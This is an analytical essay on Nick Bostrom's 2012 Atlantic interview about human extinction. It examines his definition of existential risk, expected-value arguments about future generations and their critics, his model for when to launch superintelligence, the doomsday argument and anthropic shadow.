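# Nick Bostrom's 2012 Atlantic Interview on Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction

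## The interview and what Bostrom means by existential risk

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's survival. On 6 March 2012, The Atlantic published a long question-and-answer interview with him by Ross Andersen, under the headline "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction". Bostrom was then a professor at Oxford and director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group he had founded there in 2005 (it closed in April 2024). In his introduction, Andersen (2012) summarised Bostrom's thesis that humanity is more likely to destroy itself than to be destroyed by the asteroids and supervolcanoes people have learned to worry about, and that society severely underestimates this danger.

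Andersen opens with ethics, asking why anyone should put remote future dangers ahead of present suffering, and Bostrom answers with the number of people who could live if humanity survives. They then discuss which dangers matter most, and why Bostrom worries less about nature than about new technology. Much of the middle of the interview is about what we can infer about the odds from humanity's survival so far, including the doomsday argument, a probabilistic argument that Bostrom explains but declines to endorse. Andersen then asks about slowing technology down and about the technologies that worry Bostrom most, which are engineered viruses in the nearer term and artificial intelligence later. He also asks about expert estimates of a 10–20% risk this century, and about the simulation argument, on which we may be living inside a computer. The last part ranges more loosely over bad Hollywood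 films, bunkers and asteroid surveys, what a "mature" extinction would be, and what a civilization spread across galaxies might look like from outside.

The science-fiction site io9 soon repeated the interview's opening answers in a notice, *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?* The blogger Jason Kottke did not write about the interview until February 2013, in a post with the same title. He guessed that we may hear no signals from other species because each one, soon after learning to broadcast, stumbles on a discovery that is easy to make and impossible to survive. Andersen had meanwhile visited Bostrom in Oxford and written a much longer profile, "Omens", which the magazine Aeon published on 25 February 2013. Kottke recommended the profile in *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, a week after his post on the interview. Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom*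 (2013) retold parts of the profile for enthusiasts of interstellar flight. The Future of Humanity Institute called the profile very popular.

### The definition and its four classes

Bostrom defines his central term only in passing in the interview. He tells Andersen that existential risk includes extinction and anything else that could permanently destroy humanity's potential for desirable development. He gives the exact definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), which he drafted in 2012: a risk is existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or threatens "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

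"Earth-originating intelligent life" deliberately covers more than *Homo sapiens*. It would not in itself be a loss if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, and Bostrom thinks it might be a great gain. "Permanent" and "drastic" make the definition very demanding. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) had sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly: a stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. The later paper extends the scale to future generations, so an existential catastrophe has to crush all or almost all of them. The two world wars don't qualify. In a phrase his critics still bring up, Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, from the perspective of humanity as a whole, even the worst such disasters are "mere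 ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

Bostrom then divides existential risks into four classes. He measures each against technological maturity, which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He supposes that a mature civilization could easily settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds, though it need not do any of these things.

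The class *human extinction* covers cases in which humanity dies out before it reaches that level. An engineered virus that spreads for a long time without symptoms and then kills its hosts might cause this.

In *permanent stagnation*, people survive but never reach technological maturity. For example, a nuclear war might wreck civilization, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations had burned the easily accessible coal and oil. Bostrom calls this an unrecovered collapse. He is not very confident in it, because he would expect a ruined civilization to recover eventually, so anyone who proposes the scenario has to explain why this one doesn't. Progress could also level off permanently, or civilization could collapse and recover in an endless cycle. An endless cycle would need an unusual cause, strong enough to topple civilization every time but never strong enough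 to kill everyone, and the pattern becomes less likely to hold the more cycles one imagines.

*Flawed realization* means that humanity reaches maturity but wastes it. In Bostrom's example, machines have replaced people and run a rich and capable civilization, but they are not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy it. In a variant, things begin well and then decay, for instance because humanity has split into factions that use up the resources of space in a race to claim them.

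Finally, humanity might reach maturity in good condition and lose everything afterwards, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom calls this *subsequent ruination* and includes it mainly for completeness. People alive today can guard against it only by helping humanity reach maturity in good condition. Bostrom thinks the danger may well be small, partly because no disaster on a single planet could destroy a civilization spread over many.

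### Tyranny, stagnation and the heat death of the universe

Some of the existential risks that come up in the interview don't require human extinction. One is tyranny. Bostrom tells Andersen that the oppressive regimes of the past have eventually fallen, but that better surveillance and better ways to weed out dissidents could let a future world government hold on forever. Such a tyranny would be existential because it would be permanent. In 2002 Bostrom put a Nazi-style empire that lasts for ten years among the endurable risks, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

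Where a permanent tyranny belongs among the four classes depends on its technology. A regime that freezes progress is a case of stagnation. A regime that masters every technology and then permits only a sliver of the good that people could do with it is a flawed realization. (In 2002, when the four classes were slightly different and had the livelier names of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, Bostrom listed one kind of world government under crunches and another under shrieks.)

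When Andersen asks about slowing technology down, Bostrom replies that a *permanent* failure to develop the technologies that would fundamentally improve human life would itself be an existential catastrophe. This follows from his definition, since such a humanity would stagnate. In 2002 he had drawn the corollary that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks would be nil, which is true only because of how he had defined the term. On Bostrom's timescale, a delay of several million years before humanity gets onto the right track is "brief", so a pause of a few decades would be far too short to count. He is also reluctant to recommend slowing down for the practical reason that it would be very hard to do.

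Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "premature" extinction. Late in the interview, Andersen asks what a mature extinction would be, and Bostrom suggests the heat death of the universe, the point in the very distant future when no usable energy remains. He calls it "a kind of success scenario" if physics limits how long any thinking can go on and humanity lasts until that limit. In the paper, he adds the condition that humanity must by then have realized a reasonably large part of its potential. If humanity lasted that long but remained at today's level of technology, Bostrom would still have to call it a catastrophe.

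### The value judgment inside the definition

All of this depends on what one takes humanity's potential to be, as Bostrom acknowledges. He writes that the concept is "in part an evaluative notion", since nobody can tell whether a future is dismally flawed without some view of what a good one would be like. But he thinks purely descriptive criteria settle whether extinction or stagnation has happened.

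That seems only half right. Whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity is a factual question, but the choice of maturity as the yardstick reflects Bostrom's own values. He is a longtime transhumanist, meaning that he wants to use technology to improve human nature. He tells Andersen that our short lives, limited minds and emotional make-up restrict the kinds of value we can realize, and he ends the interview by comparing humanity to an infant cowering in the corner of a cathedral. He also mentions more ordinary losses, such as poverty and disease. But someone who thought the human condition was mostly fine apart from poverty and disease would draw up a different list of catastrophes.

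In 2002, Bostrom noted that if "desirable" means desirable for the people alive now, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world would be a major existential risk if it came eighty years late. Nearly everyone now living would be dead by then, barring breakthroughs in life extension or many people having themselves frozen. He left open whether "desirable" should be defined this way. Whether an eighty-year delay is an existential catastrophe, or even a delay of several million years matters little, therefore depends entirely on one's values.

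*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) attacks this side of the concept, calling Bostrom's framework the "techno-utopian approach". Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp at a sister centre in Cambridge. They find that the framework rests on three beliefs: transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it) and strong longtermism (at least sometimes, we ought to choose whatever has the best effects on the very long-run future). They argue that each belief is uncommon and the combination rarer still. Their most telling example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without much new technology. Under Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone in the near future.

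They have read him correctly, since Bostrom describes the other classes as comparable in seriousness to extinction. Their evidence that few people share his outlook is weaker. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 poll of a transhumanist association in which 90% of respondents were men. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, and that an unpopular view may still be true.

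Cremer and Kemp object to building a field that advises governments on values that most people may not hold. They would rather have researchers study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having. They also complain that the definition is too vague for a proper risk assessment, because it leaves unclear how "drastic" a loss must be and how sure one must be that it is permanent. But they credit Bostrom with transparency. Because he states his transhumanism openly, readers can correct for it, which is harder with later definitions that refer only to humanity's "potential".

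Bostrom's paper, written years before the criticism, partly answers it. Bostrom argues that one need not be a utilitarian to want to avoid existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. One might also think that each generation holds civilization in trust for the next. We may also be badly confused about what is valuable, so it makes sense to keep our options open and leave the question to descendants who understand it better.

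This works well against extinction, which closes every option, and against a tyranny that nobody can overthrow, but less well against the scenario of a billion sustainable years. If the people in that future could develop further but chose in each generation not to, they kept their options open the whole time. Under the definition they have still suffered an existential catastrophe, because they never reached technological maturity, but you have to share Bostrom's view of what they missed to see it as one.

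### Three readings of "underestimating"

The interview's headline is ambiguous too. It could mean that people put the probability of extinction too low, give the risk too little attention, or care too little about what they stand to lose, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Bostrom's own probability figures are high. In 2002 he thought it would be misguided to put the chance that an existential disaster "will do us in" below 25%, though he gave no time frame. In the later paper he reports 10–20% for this century as fairly typical among people who have examined the matter, and warns that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. But showing that the public underestimates the risk would require knowing the public's estimate, and he cites no such figure in the interview.

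Research on the psychology of risk doesn't settle whether people underestimate the risk of extinction either. Bostrom found it ambiguous when he reviewed it in 2002. Most people seem to think they are less likely than others to fall victim to common risks, but there was also evidence that the public overestimates many everyday dangers to health. He cautioned that even firm findings about personal risks might not apply to existential ones. He also made a more interesting conjecture, which is plausible and which he repeats to Andersen. Films and novels favour dangers that a hero can beat, so a sudden extinction with no survivors and no plot may seem far-fetched merely because it makes a poor story.

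Bostrom complained in 2002 that there was more scholarly work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. For the 2013 paper, he counted academic papers by topic in the Scopus database as of August 2012. He used the counts to argue that academics neglect extinction in favour of less important subjects, such as dung beetles and snowboarding. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* responded to the comparison with irritation, seeing no need to disparage other people's legitimate research.

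The comparison does seem to hold up, at least as a count. In February 2019, a forum post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, repeated the exercise on Google Scholar for work since 2018. The search returned 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction", or 940 with "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" added. The post cautions that governments and others outside science probably spend far more time and money on human extinction than on beetles. Bostrom concedes in a note that much research bears on particular existential risks without treating the subject as a whole.

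The complaint is also dated, since by 2021 Cremer and Kemp could cite hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropic funding for institutions that focus on existential risk. A more recent review, *Extinction of the human species*, describes two decades of growing scholarship.

The third reading is that people underestimate what is at stake, and Bostrom relies on it more than on the other two. In the paper he writes that perhaps the strongest reason to judge the total risk "significant" is the size of the values involved. Their size doesn't make extinction more likely, so by "significant" he means that even a small probability would be worth acting on. Someone could therefore estimate the probability correctly and still underestimate the risk, by thinking of the billions who would die and not of everyone who would never be born. Readers can also most easily reject his argument at this point.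 On a web forum where many already knew Bostrom's work, one commenter on the interview rejected his moral premises outright and called them a very ineffective way to begin, because the average newspaper reader wouldn't understand why anyone would hold them.

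## Why future generations make extinction risk a moral priority

Bostrom's answer to the first question that Andersen asks, about putting future dangers ahead of present suffering, is only a few sentences long, but it contains a complete moral argument:

1. A human life counts the same whenever someone lives it.
2. Value adds up, so two equally good lives are worth twice as much as one.
3. If humanity survives, vastly more people could live in the future than are alive now.
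4. We can change the probability that humanity survives.
5. We should do whatever has the greatest expected value. (To find the expected value of an action, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.)

It follows that even a very small cut in extinction risk tends to outweigh ending poverty or curing malaria. Bostrom introduces the moral premises as a supposition ("suppose you have a moral view") and doesn't assert them.

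He supports the first premise by comparing time with space. Nobody is worth less because you move them to the moon or to Africa, so it shouldn't matter which century they live in either. This is persuasive, but you can agree that a child born in 2500 will matter as much as a child born today and still deny that anyone loses out if no children are born in 2500. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom adds the missing assumption that a life has the same value whether the person exists already or will exist only if we act in a certain way. This is an *impersonal* view. On a *person-affecting* view, the interests of people who exist already count, but there is no value in creating new people.

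### Bostrom's arithmetic and Parfit's two wars

The paper quantifies the impersonal argument. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustainably support a billion people, that allows for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would then be worth a hundred million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). Bostrom regards 10¹⁶ as the most conservative of his estimates because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

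He also borrows a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater. With today's population, the first war would kill nearly eight billion people, and the second would kill about 80 million more. But the second would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived afterwards. If that is 10¹⁶ people, they outnumber the present population by more than a million to one.

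Parfit's ranking assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would eventually repopulate the Earth. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept his ethics but question this assumption. In standard economic models, the number of children people have depends on their wages and wealth, which depend on capital per worker rather than the size of the economy. If a war destroyed people and capital in the same proportion, the survivors would have the same wages and therefore the same number of children as before. The population would stay smaller by that proportion permanently. A 99% war would then prevent 99% of all future people from existing, and Parfit's ranking would be reversed. The population does recover in a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit its size, though Alexandrie and Eden note that economists mostly consider this model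 irrelevant to modern fertility. Still, it is hard to believe that today's reasons for having small families would keep the Earth nearly empty for a billion years.

Bostrom uses these numbers to derive a rule of thumb he calls *maxipok*: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his earlier, stronger advice to utilitarians that minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". In the 2013 paper, he limits the rule to cases where we act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He calls it at best a *prima facie* suggestion, since there are clearly other moral ends. He intends it to help altruists set priorities, because he thinks unrestricted altruism is too rare to waste on projects that merely feel good.

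Bostrom also distinguishes maxipok from the better-known rule *maximin*, under which we choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. We can never rule out extinction, so the worst case for every action is that we are about to die anyway. Under maximin, we should therefore all start partying as if there were no tomorrow, a conclusion he finds tempting but implausible.

### How long would humanity have to survive?

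The most careful attack on Bostrom's arithmetic comes from David Thorstad, a philosopher who was then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count and that value adds up. He objects to how Bostrom handles risk over time. (The journal *Ethics* published a version in 2024 as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*.)

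Thorstad distinguishes *period risk*, the chance of catastrophe in one period such as a century, from *cumulative risk*, the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. Bostrom's calculation applies only to cumulative risk, because humanity has to survive all ten million centuries to secure all 10¹⁶ lives. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. That chance reaches 10⁻⁸ only if *r* is no more than about 1.8 in a million (the working paper gives 1.6). Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15–20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. So a reduction in cumulative risk that sounds negligible may require an enormous improvement in safety, sustained over a billion years, and people alive today have little influence over most of those years.

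Thorstad next considers *background risk*, the dangers that a given project does nothing about. Even if the project prevents one catastrophe, another may kill everyone a century later. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries. With Bostrom's billion people per century, that makes 4 billion expected future lives instead of 10¹⁶. The figure rises to about 10¹¹ at a risk of 1% per century and about 10¹² at 0.1%. Reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ in this century only would save about 50 expected lives at the 20% level and 1,000 at the 1% level, compared with Bostrom's hundred million.

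This affects whether reducing extinction risk is a cheaper way to save lives than preventing malaria. Thorstad starts with a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. On the most favourable of their three models, each year of life saved costs between 13 cents and $5. If the total risk from all sources is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50–200. If the spending also makes only the present century safer, it rises to $250–1,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities, such as those that distribute bed nets against malaria, is about $100 per year of life saved.

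Oddly, this argument gives pessimists less reason than optimists to prioritize preventing extinction, because the more dangerous the future looks, the less there is to gain from surviving any single danger.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, had made the same point, but he rejected Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom in a comment on a forum post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He argued that a project that prevents a catastrophe this century doesn't also have to make the next ten million centuries safe. Bostrom needs only some chance that risk will fall low enough for other reasons, and Ord suggests that one in a million would do. The nautilus family has survived for some 500 million years, so such low risks do occur in nature.

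Ord is right about what the project has to achieve, but a one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety is too low to support the figure in Bostrom's paper. It would reduce the expected number of future lives from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁰, so cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would save only about a hundred lives. With a 10% chance of lasting safety, the same cut would save ten million. Ord's best guess is much higher than one in a million, so he may well get a large number. But the nautilus is weak evidence for that guess, because it doesn't invent weapons, and Bostrom worries mainly about what humans will invent.

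The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the present is unusually dangerous. Under what Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis, risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Bostrom seems to take this for granted in the interview, where he says that billions of years may lie ahead "if humanity survives this critical period of time". His conclusion largely withstands Thorstad's objection if the hypothesis is true, but not if each new century brings dangers as bad as the last century's.

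Thorstad also doubts that the future population will be anywhere near as large as the planet could support. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most developed countries. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the global rate settles at 1.66 children per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Ord replies that the planet's carrying capacity is a rough guide to population in the very long run, but probably a better one than current trends extended over millions of years. He adds that allowing for possible permanent decline wouldn't change the expected value much, since a 50% chance of it would only halve the total.

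### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

Bostrom could answer Thorstad by using larger numbers. He estimates that if future minds run mainly on computers, the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Assuming only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct, he calculates that cutting existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ (a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point) would be worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times the printed figure.

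The mistake makes no difference to his argument, which shows how little the details matter when the payoff is this large. If we simply maximize expected value, almost any far-fetched project can beat almost any reliable one, as long as someone can describe a big enough payoff and we can't show that its probability is zero. Some philosophers conclude that we should disregard extremely small probabilities, or that it is reasonable to be risk-averse when doing good. Ord has some sympathy with this worry. He thinks a better criticism than Thorstad's might be that the estimates are roughly right as averages, but we should be suspicious of averages when most of the value comes from a few extreme cases.

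Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who otherwise counts Bostrom among his main influences, had a similar reaction to the calculation with 10⁻⁸. In *Full speed ahead!*, he recalls writing in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking it literally as a guide to policy.

The objection is weaker when the probabilities are not tiny. If the risk this century is 10–20%, as Bostrom reports, a serious international effort might reduce it by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation, which would be worth a great deal even without counting future generations.

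### Counting only the people alive today

A person-affecting view can recommend taking very large risks, as Bostrom (2026) shows in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The working paper asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human intelligence, if only the interests of existing people count. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a recent book that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

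His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

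(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years, making 60 in total, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

The calculation is correct, but it treats a year of life as equally valuable whoever gets it. Bostrom says in a note that the risk can also be read as the expected share of the population that dies at launch. On that reading, a launch certain to kill nineteen people in twenty would also be worthwhile under the model, because the survivors' 1,400 years would outweigh the decades everyone else lost. Few people would accept this, even if they care only about those now alive.

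The fuller models let people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting reduces the risk of the launch, but people go on dying in the meantime. In the first of these models, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which that risk falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). Take a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The formula says to wait about nine years and launch when the risk is about 19%. If the risk halves every year, the best wait is about four years, because by then the launch is already fairly safe. If it falls by only 1% a year, the formula says to launch immediately at 50%, since too many people would die while waiting for a small improvement.

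Bostrom then varies the assumptions. The best launch date usually moves later if people care less about years in the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the nine-year wait becomes about eleven years. The date also moves later if each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before. It moves earlier if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, or if the old, the sick and the poor get extra weight, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence would justify a much longer delay.

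Bostrom also expects researchers to learn the most about safety once they have the finished system to study. In many versions of the model, the best policy is therefore to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He lists many ways a badly managed pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

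The paper surprised readers who knew Bostrom as a defender of future generations. He told critics online that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that it isn't the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also pointed out that he had explored the implications of the impersonal view in earlier papers.

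Häggström is not satisfied with this kind of defence. He calls the paper a motte-and-bailey, meaning that it encourages a bold conclusion (hurry up) while leaving Bostrom a modest one to retreat to (this is merely what one moral view implies). He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis now and leaving the impersonal one for later. The criticism has some merit, since Bostrom states without qualification in the paper's conclusion that surgery is the right analogy. But philosophers often derive the consequences of views they don't fully hold, and Bostrom does state early on which view the paper adopts.

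More fundamentally, Häggström objects that most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and that many, including him, care about what happens to humanity after they die. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their children and parents, but he counts only relatives who are already alive. Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. This is a weakness in the surgery analogy, because patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation, whereas a company or a government would decide about superintelligence for everyone.

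Even modest concern for later generations changes the result considerably. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting nine years gives people now alive a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they would give up a tenth of that to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost twenty years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

On a fully impersonal view, the best delay is even longer. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they reduce existential risk. Each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance of death for a person alive today, but the chance that something else causes human extinction that year is only about 0.01% if the background risk is 1% per century. If safety kept improving at the same rate, which Bostrom doubts, it would make sense on this view to wait about sixty years, until the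 risk of the launch had fallen to about one in a thousand. More than three quarters of the people alive today would die before then.

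## What our own survival can and cannot tell us about the odds

In the interview, Bostrom ranks natural dangers low because people have survived asteroids, volcanoes and everything else in nature for over 100,000 years. Nature is therefore unlikely to wipe them out in the next hundred. Humanity has no such record with the technologies it will invent this century.

The arithmetic supports Bostrom's view of natural risks. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the chance of lasting a thousand centuries would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this reasoning to estimate the risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If the yearly risk is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). They took *t* to be 200,000 years, roughly the age of modern human fossils from Ethiopia. A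 yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would have made our survival a one-in-a-million event, so they treat that figure as an almost certain ceiling. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given us a one-in-ten chance, so the true figure is probably lower than that. Over a century, the two ceilings come to about 0.7% and 0.1%, far below the 10–20% from all causes that Bostrom reports.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Bostrom mentions craters on the Earth and the moon, which suggest that large impacts are rare, and telescope surveys, which had found no big asteroid on a collision course. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and that mass extinctions happen about once in 30 million years, even on a generous count.

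But the record covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. For contrast, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everybody, which is only a supposition, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their highest upper bound. New technologies have no track record, so their risk is unknown, and Bostrom needs separate reasons, based on what the technologies can do, for thinking it is large.

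### Fish, planets and the doomsday argument

Andersen suggests to Bostrom that people underrate existential risks because of a bias called an *observation selection effect*. Bostrom explains it with the example of catching a hundred fish from a pond, none longer than three inches. If your net can't catch fish above a certain length, you can't conclude from this catch that the pond holds nothing much bigger. In an observation selection effect, the limit comes from the observer, because every observation needs somebody to make it.

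His next example is life elsewhere. Intelligent life evolved on Earth, but that isn't evidence that it evolves on most Earth-like planets. Anyone who wonders about this must live on a planet where it did evolve, even if that happens on only one planet in a billion billion. As long as there are enough planets for it to happen somewhere, we should expect to find that it happened on ours, whether intelligent life is common or rare.

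Applying this reasoning to human extinction requires a more controversial principle, the *self-sampling assumption*, under which you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. If the class is everyone who will ever live, this leads to the doomsday argument, associated mainly with the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie.

Bostrom gives Andersen an example with two hypotheses. Either 200 billion people will ever have lived by the end of time, or 200 trillion. Suppose you start out thinking these equally likely. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so that is roughly your birth rank. If you are a random member of the human race, the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the smaller total:

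(0.5 × 1/200 billion) / (0.5 × 1/200 billion + 0.5 × 1/200 trillion) = 1,000/1,001 ≈ 99.9%.

It is like drawing ball number 7 from an urn that holds either ten numbered balls or ten thousand. You would bet on ten.

The shift is big enough to overwhelm most people's optimism. With the same ratio of 1,000 to 1, someone who begins 95% confident in the larger total ends up 98% confident in the smaller one, as Mogensen calculates in *Doomsday rings twice* (2019). At roughly 130 million births a year, the remaining 100 billion people would all be born within 800 years. (The argument is about births, however, so a small population could make them last much longer.)

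### Ways out, and what they cost

The best-known reply uses another principle, the *self-indication assumption*. Under this principle, you give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number, because you are more likely to exist if there are many. On Bostrom's figures, 200 trillion people are a thousand times as many as 200 billion, so the starting odds change from even to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the larger total. Taking your birth rank into account then shifts the odds by the same factor the other way, which returns each total to 50%. The two shifts cancel exactly whatever the two totals are, provided both principles use the same class of observers.

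But the self-indication assumption has an absurd consequence of its own, which Bostrom illustrates with a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates. One implies a trillion trillion observers in the cosmos, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between the two when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. He can't use his birth rank to cancel this out, because he doesn't know his rank among all the observers in the cosmos.

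Bostrom rejects this way out. In *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) argue that the defence of the assumption fails, but that the doomsday argument is inconclusive anyway. Bostrom mainly objects that the argument depends heavily on the choice of *reference class*, the group you count yourself as a random member of. If our descendants alter themselves so much that they no longer belong in a class with us, the argument predicts at most that people like us will stop being born. That is not a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if the descendants flourish. Mogensen finds this objection weak, because all reasoning from frequencies has to sort cases into classes and nobody gives up induction for that reason.

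More recent critics deny that your birth rank provides the evidence the argument needs. According to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), your birth rank is part of what makes you the person you are. Learning it rules out any total smaller than the rank, because then you couldn't exist, but doesn't change the relative odds of the remaining totals. Both of Bostrom's totals are above 100 billion, so both stay at 50%. *Against Self-Location* (2024) goes further and denies that rationality requires any particular view about where we fall in the birth order. This seems the right place to challenge the argument, because no process picked you at random from all the humans who will ever live, as a ball is drawn from a shuffled urn.

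*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument, contending that favouring larger populations can't defeat it once you consider how observers might be spread through the universe. It puts the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year. An annual risk of 0.2% compounds to about 18% over a century, which is within the range Bostrom reports. This doesn't independently confirm that range, though, because the figure depends on treating ourselves as typical humans.

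Mogensen accepts that the original argument fails, but offers a variant that should bother Bostrom more. It replaces birth rank with importance. If this is the one period in which humanity can destroy itself or secure its future, people alive now have unusual influence over everything that follows. If a vast number of people come after us, we are probably among the most important 0.01% of humans ever. If we die out soon, we are only in the top 10%, which seems much more likely beforehand. So the belief that we live at a critical time becomes evidence that we won't survive it. Mogensen argues that this variant avoids the original's flaw, and that we can escape its conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future. That would undercut Bostrom's moral case for reducing existential risk, which assumes that we can.

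Andersen had some basis for attributing the doomsday argument to Bostrom. Bostrom (2008) wrote in *The doomsday argument* that the argument is meant to show that people have systematically underestimated the risk of extinction, and that nobody had found a simple flaw in it. It is the only argument in the interview meant to show directly that we put the probability of extinction too low, but after explaining it, Bostrom adds that he is "not at all sure this kind of argument is valid".

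### The anthropic shadow

Andersen replies that he had understood the selection effect differently. He thought the problem was that we could never have observed our own extinction, so our past is bound to look safe. Bostrom says a similar line of thought concerns how much weight to give our record of survival.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record makes us underestimate the probability of any kind of disaster that could have prevented our existence. In their simplest example, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given million years is 50%, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 2,000 planets like this, 1,000 would have an eruption, and 100 of those would keep their inhabitants. The other 1,000 would have no eruption. Of the 1,100 planets still inhabited, only 100, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their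 geological record. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

The gap widens as the disaster gets deadlier. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. They think the bias affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares, though less so when the evidence comes from beyond Earth. For example, astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies, and our existence doesn't depend on what happened there.

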